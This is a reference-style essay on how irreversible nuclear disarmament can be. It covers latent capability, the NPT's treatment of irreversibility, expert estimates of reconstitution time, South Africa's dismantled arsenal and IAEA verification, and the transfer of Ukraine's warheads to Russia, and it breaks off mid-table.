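# Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament and the persistence of latent capability

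## What makes disarmament irreversible

Nuclear disarmament is the reduction or elimination of a state's nuclear weapons. The main disarmament agreement is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Nearly every state has promised under the treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promised in Article VI to pursue disarmament. In these negotiations, the irreversibility of a disarmament step means how slow and costly it would be to undo, and how easily the reversal could be detected.

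Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament is a matter of degree, because the people who built a state's warheads still know how to make them after the warheads are dismantled. South Africa dismantled its whole arsenal and then opened its sites to inspectors, but it still had its weapons scientists. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) report in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* that specialists broadly agree no disarmament is technically irreversible, since a state willing to accept the political and economic consequences can always rebuild. It is still unclear how much harder each step makes rebuilding, and whether other countries would detect it in time to respond.

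### What a state gives up and what it keeps

Mayhew and colleagues divide a nuclear weapons capability into three parts: fissile material, delivery vehicles, and the laboratories, factories and people behind the weapons. Disarmament affects each part very differently.

Every nuclear weapon requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Getting it has historically been one of the greatest obstacles for any state that wanted a bomb. Inspectors can weigh and count it, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) builds its safeguards around it. These safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

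The United States and Russia have long experience of destroying delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons, under treaties. But almost every type in service today can also carry conventional weapons, so a state that scrapped everything able to deliver a nuclear weapon would lose much of its conventional military strength. Mayhew and colleagues expect governments to reject that outright.

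Infrastructure and knowledge are the hardest things to remove. A government can close a weapons laboratory in a year or two, but its staff will still remember their work, and the basic science is decades old. Practical skill fades without use, though a determined state can relearn it.

Whatever survives of these parts makes up a state's latent capability, or latency, meaning the material, facilities, skills and knowledge from which it could build a capability it does not now have. A country that has never wanted a bomb also acquires some latency when it builds a uranium enrichment plant for its power stations. Hedging means deliberately keeping or developing latent capability to have the option of building weapons. It is hard to prove, largely because the same plant can serve either purpose.

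People often confuse reconstitution time with breakout time. Reconstitution time is how long a state would take to rebuild a capability it has given up, counted from the decision to rebuild. Breakout time covers only the production of enough weapons-grade material for one weapon. It is always shorter than the time needed to get a usable weapon, because the material must still be made into one. A state with a large enrichment plant and no weapons experience might have a breakout time of weeks and still be far from having an arsenal. Breakout time means little for a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept their material, because it already has what it would need to produce. Reconstitution time is the relevant measure for such a state.

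### The principle from 1994 to 2026

The term "irreversibility" came into practical use between the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin launched a joint effort on "safeguards, transparency and irreversibility", with a working group to carry it out. Both countries were dismantling warheads, but their arms control treaties covered missiles and bombers, not the material inside the warheads. The group defined irreversibility narrowly, to mean that fissile material either side had declared surplus to its military needs should not go into new weapons.

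That aim is modest, and inspectors can check it. At a summit in May 1995, the two presidents widened the agenda by asking for regular exchanges of data on stockpiles of warheads as well as material. Russia ended the group's work that autumn. Mayhew and colleagues attribute the collapse to the inclusion of warheads, since Russia regarded its warhead stores as even more sensitive than its stores of plutonium components. Parts of the work on material continued under separate agreements about surplus uranium and plutonium.

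Norway and the United Kingdom's *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty* (2021) points out that the NPT does not mention irreversibility. The parties first adopted the principle at the 2000 Review Conference, one of the meetings they hold roughly every five years. Step 5 of the 13 practical steps towards disarmament agreed there applied it to "nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures", but did not specify how. In 2010 the parties went a little further in a 64-point action plan. Action 2 committed all of them, including those without nuclear weapons, "to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency" in carrying out their treaty obligations. Action 17 encouraged legally binding verification, within the IAEA, of the removal of surplus material from military use, which is close to what the Americans and Russians had meant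 by irreversibility in 1994.

Not much followed. Norway and the United Kingdom reviewed governments' progress reports and found that very few gave any detail on irreversibility. The United States used the word twice in its 2015 report, once about a briefing on verification that it and Russia had given the other nuclear-weapon states, and once about North Korea. In 2019, China used it about the states with the largest arsenals. France had the most to report. In 1996 it had begun dismantling its plants that made weapons material at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, at an expected total cost of €6 billion, and its nuclear test site in the Pacific.

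France also invited an IAEA mission to the test site and took diplomats, independent experts and journalists around the production plants. When North Korea announced the destruction of its Punggye-ri test site in 2018, it invited journalists but no technical observers, and Mayhew and colleagues note that it is now suspected of rebuilding the site. Of the two governments, only France's gave other states much reason to believe that its test site would stay destroyed.

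Interest picked up again after 2020. Wilton Park, a British government agency that hosts policy discussions, held four meetings on irreversibility for officials and outside experts between 2022 and 2025. The 2022 participants described the political side of irreversibility as "sustainable confidence". The report of the 2023 meeting still described irreversibility as an "unexplored concept", nearly thirty years after Clinton and Yeltsin set up a working group on it.

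The 2026 Review Conference discussed the principle of irreversibility but did not advance it. A paragraph in the draft outcome document tied irreversibility, verifiability and transparency to Article VI, the disarmament article. On 18 May the Russian delegation called this unacceptable and asked that the principles apply to every obligation under the treaty, while Iran wanted the paragraph to single out the nuclear-weapon states. Both statements appear in an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). Russia's wording was very close to what everyone had accepted in 2010. It would also have taken some pressure off the states with arsenals, because the principles would have applied equally to countries with nothing to dismantle.

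Three days later the conference president cut the preamble from 19 paragraphs to 7, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). The conference still closed on 22 May without a consensus document, the third review conference in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme. The 2010 text is still the last one on irreversibility that all the parties have accepted.

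### Whether anyone needs a definition

None of these texts defines irreversibility, and specialists disagree about whether states should try to. Mayhew and colleagues collect the main positions, several of them from essays published in 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Rebecca Davis Gibbons argued there that progress requires an agreed definition or vision. Irma Arguello went further, arguing that irreversible disarmament is impossible without one. Alice Spilman thought a single detailed vision was neither necessary nor possible, and saw some use in vagueness because it leaves negotiators room to work. Johann Kellerman, in a paper for the 2023 Wilton Park meeting, asked whether the search for a definition was diverting effort from disarmament itself.

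The thin national reports are probably the best evidence for Gibbons's view. When nobody has spelled out what a commitment requires, a government can easily repeat it every five years and is hard to catch breaking it.

The history of safeguards counts against Arguello's stronger claim. Since before the NPT, the IAEA has been able to stop accounting for nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable", but no one has ever formally defined the phrase. Consultants tried and failed to write technical criteria for it in 1989, and two IAEA staff members who proposed their own criteria in 1991 conceded that no universal rule could cover so many kinds of waste. Safeguards have continued anyway, relying on judgement instead. Mayhew and colleagues side with the sceptics for a similar reason, as they expect the parties to a future treaty to settle what irreversibility means for that treaty. This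 is convincing for an agreement between a few states that are already negotiating, but less so for a promise that nearly every state has made and that no negotiation is about to define.

Two groups have proposed ways of measuring irreversibility that don't depend on a diplomatic text. David Cliff, Hassan Elbahtimy and Andreas Persbo wrote the earlier proposal in 2011 for VERTIC, a non-governmental centre for research on verification, at the request of the Swiss government. They defined irreversibility by the cost and difficulty of reversing disarmament, and set out five possible end states along a spectrum. In three of the five, the production of fissile material continues under close monitoring, much as under IAEA safeguards today. In the other two, countries also give up parts of the nuclear industry, such as enrichment, which turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or weapons material,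 and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. At the far end, a country abandons all its nuclear infrastructure and disposes of all its fissile material. They reasoned that inspectors would then have less to watch, and that a country would have to begin rearming by building large plants, which are hard to hide.

In a 2018 paper, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which states with and without nuclear weapons work on inspection methods, kept cost and difficulty as criteria and added two more: the time that reconstitution would take and the likelihood that others would detect it. Cost and difficulty affect whether a government decides to rearm. Once it has decided, time and the chance of detection determine how other states can respond. A rich and frightened state might rearm despite the cost, and its neighbours would then depend on detecting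 the effort while there is still time to act.

### How long each step takes to undo

Mayhew and colleagues give rough estimates of how long a state would need to reverse disarmament. Adam Bernstein, who spent his career at the American weapons laboratories Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, did the technical analysis. He divides disarmament into nine steps, grades each by its effect on irreversibility, and estimates the reversal time for most of them. "Rearmament" means a return to ten or more weapons unless the entry gives another figure. A pit is the fissile core of a warhead.

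| Step | Effect on irreversibility | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Removing warheads from missiles and aircraft, and disabling these | Limited | No figure; technically fairly easy, but slow and visible on a large scale |
| Monitoring stored warheads and pits | Limited | No figure; technically easy while assembly plants survive, but detectable |
| Destroying pits | Moderate | Years, depending on scale; months to a year if a pit plant is still operating |
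| Ceasing to produce pits | Moderate | Adds months or years for about 10 to 100 pits, and perhaps as long again to build weapons around them |
| Destroying or disabling pit factories | Significant | Several years |
| Converting fissile material to a form unusable in weapons | Significant | Adds at least two to five years |
| Closing military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium production reactors | Significant | Adds about five years; less with a large civil nuclear industry |
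| Ending investment in weapons design laboratories | Significant | No figure |
| Closing all enrichment and reprocessing plants, civil ones included | Significant | Adds five to ten years, perhaps more, for a few dozen weapons |

The figures are expert judgement because there are hardly any cases of states rearming to study, and the entries do not all refer to the same number of weapons. A state in a hurry would rebuild its enrichment plants and its pit factory at the same time, so the total time would be shorter than the sum of the right-hand column. Mayhew and colleagues still expect the steps to be much harder to reverse together than individually.

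The same analysis also compares its estimates with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first nuclear weapons in about four years, from 1942 to 1945, with almost no nuclear industry and no earlier design to copy. Yet the last row gives a longer time, five to ten years, for a state that would begin with far more knowledge. The first American weapons were few, and the project had the resources of a great power at war. Even so, the longer estimates seem to be for a state making a serious effort, and a state making an all-out effort might beat them. New technology could also shorten the time; the analysis mentions 3D printing as a possible way to make pits more cheaply and less visibly.

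The steps near the bottom of the table are the ones governments are least likely to take. Closing every enrichment and reprocessing plant would leave most nuclear power stations without fuel, and countries that depend on nuclear electricity would refuse. This step is nevertheless the most far-reaching of the nine and among the easier ones to verify, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a plant does not exist than that it stays within a limit. Stopping work in the design laboratories would be easy to announce but hard to verify as long as universities and civil laboratories employ people with similar training.

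Officials seem to recognize that disarmament steps can be reversed. Mayhew and colleagues used interviews and a survey to gather the views of three nuclear-weapon states and 14 states without nuclear weapons. None of the states without nuclear weapons would accept less than a legally binding, verifiable treaty on closing weapons-related enrichment and reprocessing plants. One respondent from a nuclear-weapon state said that a change of national policy could undo any of the steps.

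### The irreversibility paradox

States don't start with the measures at the bottom of that table, even though those would do the most to make disarmament last. Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams called the reason the "irreversibility paradox" in 2023. Measures that make a step hard to undo also make governments reluctant to take it, because a government that fears for its security wants to be able to change its mind. States therefore accept deep cuts more readily when they can reverse them. Rodgers and Williams give the example of the withdrawal clause, which makes every commitment in a treaty reversible but leads more states to sign.

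The 2018 paper by the verification partnership similarly argues that a state may be unwilling to try a measure it sees as irreversible, particularly if it suspects others of cheating. Some writers go further and argue that closing all the open facilities could make secret ones more likely. On this view, a government that knows it can rebuild openly has less reason to start a secret programme, and its rivals, who also know this, have less reason to challenge it.

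There are good reasons not to take the paradox too far. Mayhew and colleagues point out that shallow agreements are harder to verify and easier to violate, so a state that insists on flexibility for itself gets less assurance about other states. A legal right to withdraw also doesn't make withdrawal likely. The NPT has a withdrawal clause, but only North Korea has left the treaty in more than half a century.

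Disarmament can also become harder to reverse with time. Nick Ritchie, who studies how states wind down weapons complexes, gives the example of nuclear testing. Governments gave up testing while they still had a plausible route to resuming it, but he argues that each further year without a test makes the decision harder to reverse, until a state would have to reinvent the practice. If he is right, negotiators could accept measures that are reversible at first and count on them becoming less so. But governments can anticipate this and work against it. Several fund large non-nuclear test programmes, partly to preserve the relevant skills and keep open the option of resuming nuclear tests.

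### A test of timing

So others may have to live with some route back to nuclear weapons, and what they need to know is whether it is long enough. Safeguards already rest on an idea of this kind: inspectors should notice a diversion early enough for other states to act. The same idea gives a rough test for disarmament. Others are safe enough if

reconstitution time > time to detect + time to respond

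with every period in the same units and the clock starting when the state decides to rebuild.

Suppose a state has destroyed its pits and the factory that made them, and would need 36 months to build ten weapons, which fits the "several years" in the table. Suppose also, using invented figures, that inspectors would notice after 10 months and other states would need another 18 to agree on a response and carry it out. Detection and response would take 28 months, 8 months less than building the weapons, so the state passes the test.

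If the state keeps its factory running, it might need only 12 months to build ten weapons, and it would have them 16 months before detection and response were complete. Its disarmament then fails the test badly, even though it destroyed just as many pits. If the state demolishes the factory but can hide its work for 20 months instead of 10, it fails narrowly, because detection and response take 38 months and rearming takes 36. In this example, a good inspection system does as much to make disarmament irreversible as a good deal of demolition.

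Governments tend to give too little weight to response time. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist cited by Mayhew and colleagues, says a would-be violator considers whether others will detect the violation, whether they will reach a finding of non-compliance, and whether anyone will enforce it. Reaching a finding and enforcing it take further time after inspectors detect a violation. The IAEA can detect and report violations but cannot punish them, and serious cases go to the United Nations Security Council. Ian Anthony of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute pointed out in 2011 that the Council would be paralysed if the accused state were one of its five permanent members, who hold vetoes and are also the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT. If one of them broke its commitments, a response through the Council might never come, however long that state took to rebuild its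 weapons.

Among responses outside the Council, Mayhew and colleagues have most faith in rearmament by the other states. But if two states have disarmed equally and each needs 36 months to rearm, the one that reacts will finish later than the one that cheated, by however long it took to notice. Rearming in response can therefore never pass the test unless the reacting state has kept a faster way to rearm, and its rival will want one too. Mayhew and colleagues think that any gain from the cheat's head start would be short-lived, which ought to make cheating unattractive. They also allow that ten or so weapons could be highly consequential, at least for a while, if nobody else had any.

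## South Africa: an arsenal built and dismantled

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It finished six between 1979 and 1989, took them apart in secret, and disclosed them only in 1993. IAEA inspectors then had to work out what had existed and whether the government was still hiding any of it. The uranium from the weapons stayed in the country.

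### Six devices and part of a seventh

The programme grew out of research on explosives for mining. In 1971 the Minister of Mines allowed the state's nuclear research body, later called the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), to begin secret work on nuclear explosives. Accounts differ on when this became a weapons programme. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites an American intelligence report that put the date at 1973 and F.W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, who put it at 1974. Stumpf (1995), an AEC official who chaired the committee in charge of dismantling the weapons, says the official aim stayed peaceful until about 1977.

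In August 1977 foreign satellites apparently spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert, and the government abandoned it under diplomatic pressure. In April 1978 it adopted a three-phase strategy. In the first phase, it would neither confirm nor deny having a bomb. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would move to the second phase and privately tell the United States or another power about the weapons. If no help came, it would announce them publicly or test one. South Africa never went beyond the first phase.

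The material came from the Y plant, a small enrichment plant near Pretoria that produced its first highly enriched uranium (HEU) in January 1978. HEU is uranium in which at least 20% of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons generally use uranium enriched to about 90%. The AEC completed the first device in November 1979. Armscor, the state arms company, then took over and built five more. By November 1989, when the government stopped production, Armscor also had the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. The whole effort was cheap, at a total cost that Stumpf puts under 680 million rand, or about $200 million at 1995 exchange rates.

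De Klerk took office in September 1989 and almost immediately asked for a study of how to dismantle the weapons. He approved the plan in principle in November, and the Y plant closed on 1 February 1990. On 26 February he gave the written order to destroy the six devices and the unfinished seventh. Dismantling of the first device began in July. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Armscor returned the last of the uranium to the AEC during the night of 5 September, eleven days before IAEA safeguards took effect.

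The government said nothing about the weapons for another eighteen months. Stumpf argues that it had no duty to disclose them, because the NPT's obligations apply only from the date a state joins. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Officials finished destroying them on 23 March, and the next day he disclosed the programme to parliament. South African History Online attributes the disclosure to mounting international scrutiny.

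### Why de Klerk gave them up

Stumpf's explanation begins with security. South Africa had wanted a deterrent because it feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, who numbered 50,000 at their peak. Once that threat had gone, the weapons were "superfluous". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists the Cuban departure, Namibia's independence and the dissolution of the Soviet Union as the events that made disarmament possible.

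The dates support only part of this explanation. South Africa, Cuba and Angola agreed on the Cuban withdrawal and Namibian independence in December 1988, nine months before de Klerk took office. But the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, after South Africa had dismantled its last device, so the dissolution cannot explain the order to dismantle the weapons. P.W. Botha, president until August 1989, kept the programme going after the peace agreement was signed, although he was ill for part of that time.

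The end of apartheid helps explain why disarmament came under de Klerk. South African officials had discussed joining the NPT with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union throughout the 1980s but, according to Stumpf, saw little to gain from it while the country's racial policies kept it isolated. De Klerk intended to end those policies, and a secret arsenal was a liability for a government trying to rejoin the world economy. The strongest evidence for this explanation is that reform and disarmament began within months of each other, under the same president.

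Another, less flattering explanation is that the white government didn't want a black majority government to inherit nuclear weapons. De Klerk legalised the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, on 2 February 1990, and signed the dismantlement order 24 days later. Renfrew Christie, an anti-apartheid scientist imprisoned for passing nuclear plans to the ANC, said in a 2000 interview that the United States had pressed South Africa in January 1990 to destroy the programme to keep it from the ANC. If so, the pressure can only have sped up dismantlement, which de Klerk had approved two months earlier. The old government also left the uranium, under inspection, to its successor, which counts against the idea that it dismantled the weapons to keep them from a black majority government.

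All three motives probably played some part, and an official like Stumpf had reason to stress the more respectable ones. The motives have different implications for how long the decision would last. A government that disarmed because a threat had passed might rearm if the threat returned, but one that disarmed to end its isolation would be isolated again if it rearmed.

### Auditing fifteen years of enrichment

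On 30 October 1991 South Africa gave the IAEA its initial report, a list of all its nuclear material and facilities. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014) that the initial report did not mention a weapons programme. But many governments suspected one, and IAEA member states had already asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

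Inspectors distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if the items on it are what the state says they are, in the stated amounts, and inspectors can check this by weighing and sampling. It is complete if the state has left nothing out, which is much harder to establish because inspectors can't weigh material they haven't been shown. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, says in recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that after Iraq and North Korea the agency had concluded that "correctness is not good enough".

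The inspectors' approach was to work out how much HEU South Africa could have made and compare that with how much it had. They began with a balance for each enrichment plant. Enrichment does not create uranium-235 but only sorts it into a richer and a poorer stream, so over a plant's lifetime

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the leftover depleted uranium + losses

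If the uranium-235 measured in the product and the leftover depleted uranium adds up to less than went into the plant, some of the product may be missing. In South Africa, the depleted uranium made this hard to check. Stumpf says that more than 270 cylinders of it contained far more uranium-235 in total than the HEU did, and that nobody had measured them precisely because the material was almost worthless. If, to use invented figures, the cylinders held 2,000 kg of uranium-235 and the measurements were accurate to within 3%, the uncertainty would be 60 kg, which is more than one South African weapon contained. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent discrepancies" at both the Y plant and a larger plant that made fuel for power stations, but said that the team had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

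The team then used a second method, based on the Y plant's daily operation. It had electricity figures from 1980 onwards and records of which parts of the plant were running and when production had shut down, including a stoppage of almost two years after an accident in August 1979. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s. The agency's enrichment specialist, whose recollections PNNL has also published, calculated how much the plant could reasonably have produced before he learned how much South Africa had declared. This was a sensible precaution, because knowing the declared figure could have biased his estimate.

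By September 1993 the discrepancy at the Y plant had shrunk to the normal uncertainty of such records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) called it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. The discrepancy at the larger plant was still unresolved, but it was less urgent because that plant was designed to produce uranium for reactor fuel.

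Even an honest inventory can be quite inaccurate. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, reports that South Africa put the Y plant's lifetime production of HEU at about 921 kg in 1991, and that the figure had risen to about 993 kg by the middle of the decade. Most of the difference was in scrap, filters and powders, at an average enrichment of about 42%, well below weapons grade. The difference does not suggest cheating, but at about 70 kg it is more than the roughly 55 kg of HEU used in each of the old weapons. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, says that inspectors did not finish characterising some of the waste until 2012.

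### Checking weapons that no longer existed

The weapons were harder to check than the uranium, as a visit in 1992 had shown. Before the disclosure, inspectors acting on a tip asked to see Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari. They found a corrugated metal building that officials said the air force used as a store and workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests there, and none had taken place. But Stumpf later wrote that the programme had put up a corrugated iron shed in 1987 to cover one of its two test shafts. If this was the same building, the inspectors had stood within metres of a nuclear test shaft without finding it.

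After the disclosure, the government gave the IAEA a standing invitation to visit any site connected with the programme. The agency had experts in accounting for uranium, but Kelley was the only weapons engineer it employed. He estimates that the agency spent about 30 person-days in the field on the weapons, compared with hundreds on the enrichment figures.

By the time the team arrived in April 1993, most of the evidence was gone. The team compared the surviving logbooks, which recorded how Armscor had built each weapon, with brief handwritten lists of dismantled parts. The serial numbers on the remaining components matched. An audit of transfers showed that all the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had returned to the AEC. At the factory, the team found the uranium workshop stripped and the machine tools ready for sale to ordinary industry.

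The inspectors defined a remaining part as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. They considered the test shafts useless once repairing them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete.

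These rules give a practical definition of irreversibility and show its limit. Demolition can at best force a state to start again, and the second attempt is likely to be easier if the people who made the first are still around.

South African officials said they had made the computerised test equipment useless by destroying the programs that ran it. Inspectors could confirm that the equipment no longer worked, but no inspection can rule out that someone kept a copy of a program or a drawing.

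### What the IAEA could and could not conclude

In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the records, facilities and remaining components were consistent with the programme South Africa had declared. Its team found "no indication to suggest that there remain any sensitive components" still fit for use in weapons, and had no information pointing to undeclared facilities.

The wording is careful because there was much the team could not check. Nobody had kept records of how workers dismantled the first device or the experimental models, or of the natural and depleted uranium used in the programme, which staff had treated as ordinary metal. The government had also ruled out in advance any discussion of the programme's foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the weapons. Disclosing the suppliers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in South Africa. Kelley thinks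 these limits were reasonable and did not hinder the team's work, but they meant the inspectors were not allowed to ask whether a foreign supplier had kept a copy of anything useful.

Destroying the documents made the weapons harder to rebuild and the dismantling harder to verify. The inspectors themselves recommended destroying the remaining drawings and, after three months, the archive records. Thirty years later, Kelley's first lesson for future cases is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. Inspectors could still verify South Africa's dismantling largely because the enrichment records survived. If de Klerk's officials had destroyed those as well, the IAEA could have measured the uranium in the vault but would have had little idea how much there should have been.

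In the late 1990s, according to Kelley, the IAEA also lost its own files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

South Africa accepted an additional protocol in 2002, which gave inspectors wider access, and the agency ended its special oversight of the old weapons sites in 2004. In 2010, nearly two decades after the initial report, the agency first concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Verification took this long even though the programme had only two enrichment plants and six weapons, and the government wanted inspectors to succeed. VERTIC (2021) describes the South African case as the only practical experience of trying to verify how much fissile material a state had enriched outside safeguards.

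### What stayed in the country

The seven cores contained about 385 kg of HEU. Armscor melted it down and returned it to the AEC, which stored it at Pelindaba as part of a stock of more than 800 kg. Under safeguards, a state may keep such material as long as inspectors can account for it. South Africa put some of its HEU to civil use, as fuel for the Safari-1 research reactor and as material irradiated there to make molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for medical scans.

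The government keeps the size of its highly enriched uranium stock secret. The latest detailed public estimate, by Albright, puts the total at 700 to 750 kg at the end of 2014. Most of this was in spent fuel or left over from isotope production. The most important part was the 220 to 250 kg that had never been in a reactor and was still 80% or 90% enriched. At 55 kg per weapon, that would be enough for about four of the type South Africa once built.

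This uranium no longer has an obvious use. Safari-1 has run on low-enriched fuel since 2009, and isotope production completed its switch to low-enriched uranium in 2017 with the help of a $25 million American grant. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) says that South Africa has effectively ended its civilian use of HEU but regards the stock as a strategic national asset.

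The United States has tried for years to have South Africa's highly enriched uranium (HEU) removed. It took back 6.3 kg in 2011, but this was spent fuel that it had originally supplied. American officials expected another 770 spent fuel elements in 2012 and 2013, but none had arrived by the end of 2014. The Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, wrote in the headline of a 2015 investigation that South Africa "rebuffs repeated U.S. demands" to give up the material, according to a summary by BusinessTech. In a written reply published by the People's Assembly, a website that tracks the South African parliament, the government confirmed that it had neither diluted the HEU nor sent it to the United States. A minister said again in 2024 that the country still had it, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

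South African diplomats have a principled argument for keeping the country's highly enriched uranium (HEU). In 2006 Abdul Samad Minty linked the elimination of civilian HEU to the elimination of the much larger military stocks that the nuclear-weapon states had declared surplus. The government loses this leverage if it gives up its uranium, so a leading advocate of disarmament has a reason to hold on to bomb material. Theft is also a concern. Four armed men broke into the Pelindaba site in 2007, although inspectors found no sign that they had threatened the sensitive areas.

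The rest of the industry has shrunk. Safari-1 and the Koeberg nuclear power station remain, but the country has no working enrichment plant. The larger plant closed in March 1995 because it could not compete on price.

About 400 people worked directly on the weapons over the life of the programme, according to *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007), a University of Pretoria study that surveyed them. In March 1994, 16 who had lost their jobs threatened to sell secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they got better redundancy terms. Armscor obtained a court order forbidding them to reveal anything sensitive. A declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency telegram, *South Africa* (1994), published by the National Security Archive, reported the threat in April. It said that the secrets included the names of foreign equipment suppliers, the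 subject that was closed to the IAEA.

In the survey, 71% of those who were laid off said they were "very dissatisfied", compared with 8% of those who had transferred to other state employers. A court order is a weaker deterrent to someone who has no salary or pension to lose. Cirincione (2004), in *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade*, mentions reports that some South African scientists had gone to work in the Middle East. Former staff can therefore take a state's latent capability with them and make it useful to someone else, even if the state never rearms.

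### Whether South Africa could go back

The original programme gives some idea of how long rebuilding would take. Armscor took over in 1979, built a factory, and completed its first device in December 1982, about three years later. It did not produce a version that met its own safety and security standards until August 1987. Producing the first HEU took longer, about seven years from the start of construction on the Y plant.

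A new attempt would have better tools and a great deal of published science, but no factory, no official drawings and few veterans still of working age. With the old uranium, two to four years seems a fair guess for building a few crude weapons. This fits the "several years" that Mayhew and colleagues allow for replacing destroyed weapons factories. Without the uranium, their figure of five to ten years for a state with no enrichment or reprocessing plants is more realistic. North-West University's *South Africa should reclaim its place in the nuclear fuel future*, which favours reviving the fuel industry, concedes that restoring enrichment would be "a major undertaking".

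The IAEA monitors the HEU remotely around the clock, so it would probably notice within days if anyone moved it. The rest of the work on a bomb would take at least two years, but a government could nearly finish that work before touching the uranium, and other states might then have months to respond instead of years. This is the best argument for the American position, because diluting or exporting the uranium would add more to the time South Africa would need to build a bomb again than anything inspectors have done since 1993.

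Kelley points out that the old bombs were extremely primitive and thinks it unlikely that anyone would re-create them. His judgement is about motive as much as ability, and South Africa's political record supports it. A 1993 law makes it a crime for South Africans to help develop nuclear weapons. In 1996 the country signed the treaty that made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In 2019 it ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright for its members and which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The ANC, which campaigned against the apartheid bomb from exile, has been in government since 1994.

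South Africa's decision to disarm has lasted more for political than physical reasons. The most important physical ingredient for a bomb has remained in a vault near Pretoria, and no government has tried to make weapons with it. The South African case therefore provides little evidence of how well physical obstacles would prevent rearmament. The legal commitments are reversible, since treaties have withdrawal clauses and parliaments can repeal laws. Policy can also change quickly. Once its leader and its view of the outside world had changed, the government went from building bombs to joining the NPT in about two years.

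## Ukraine: warheads held without control and transferred to Russia

Unlike South Africa, which controlled the weapons it dismantled, Ukraine probably could not have fired any of the warheads it gave up, though there were several hundred times as many. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were spread over the new states of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's share was the third-largest arsenal in the world. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent all of its warheads to Russia. In exchange it received reactor fuel, money and a set of promises known as the Budapest Memorandum, the most important of which Russia broke in 2014.

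### What was on Ukrainian soil

In *The Trilateral Process*, Steven Pifer (2011), an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, lists 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukraine: 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 newer SS-24s with ten each, for a total of 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also had 44 strategic bombers, which carried nuclear cruise missiles. Tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, were even more numerous.

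Published totals for the strategic warheads vary widely. The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024) gives a range of 1,514 to 2,156. Much of the difference probably comes from the bombers. Each could carry 6 to 12 cruise missiles, so 44 bombers could carry 264 to 528. Adding 1,240 warheads for the intercontinental missiles gives a total of 1,504 to 1,768. But the cruise missile warheads were in storage bunkers, and a participant in a 2008 workshop on the negotiations put their number at 672, with another 1,272 for the intercontinental missiles. That makes 1,944, close to the usual estimate of about 1,900. The 32 additional intercontinental missile warheads may have been spares, which were also in the bunkers.

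Estimates of the number of tactical weapons in Ukraine range from 2,500 to 4,200. Even President Leonid Kravchuk was unsure how many had left for Russia. On 6 May 1992 he said in Washington that about half had gone. The next day he said that all had gone except those of the Black Sea Fleet, which both countries claimed. According to Pifer, the Russians may have removed the weapons without keeping Ukrainian officials informed.

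### Location, ownership, custody and control

The common statement that Ukraine "had" the world's third-largest arsenal runs together four different things.

| | Meaning | Position in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the weapons were | Ukraine |
| Legal ownership | Whose property they were | Ukraine claimed them; Russia rejected the claim |
| Physical custody | Who guarded and handled them | Ukrainian forces |
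| Operational control | Who could launch them | Moscow, with a Ukrainian veto by official accounts |

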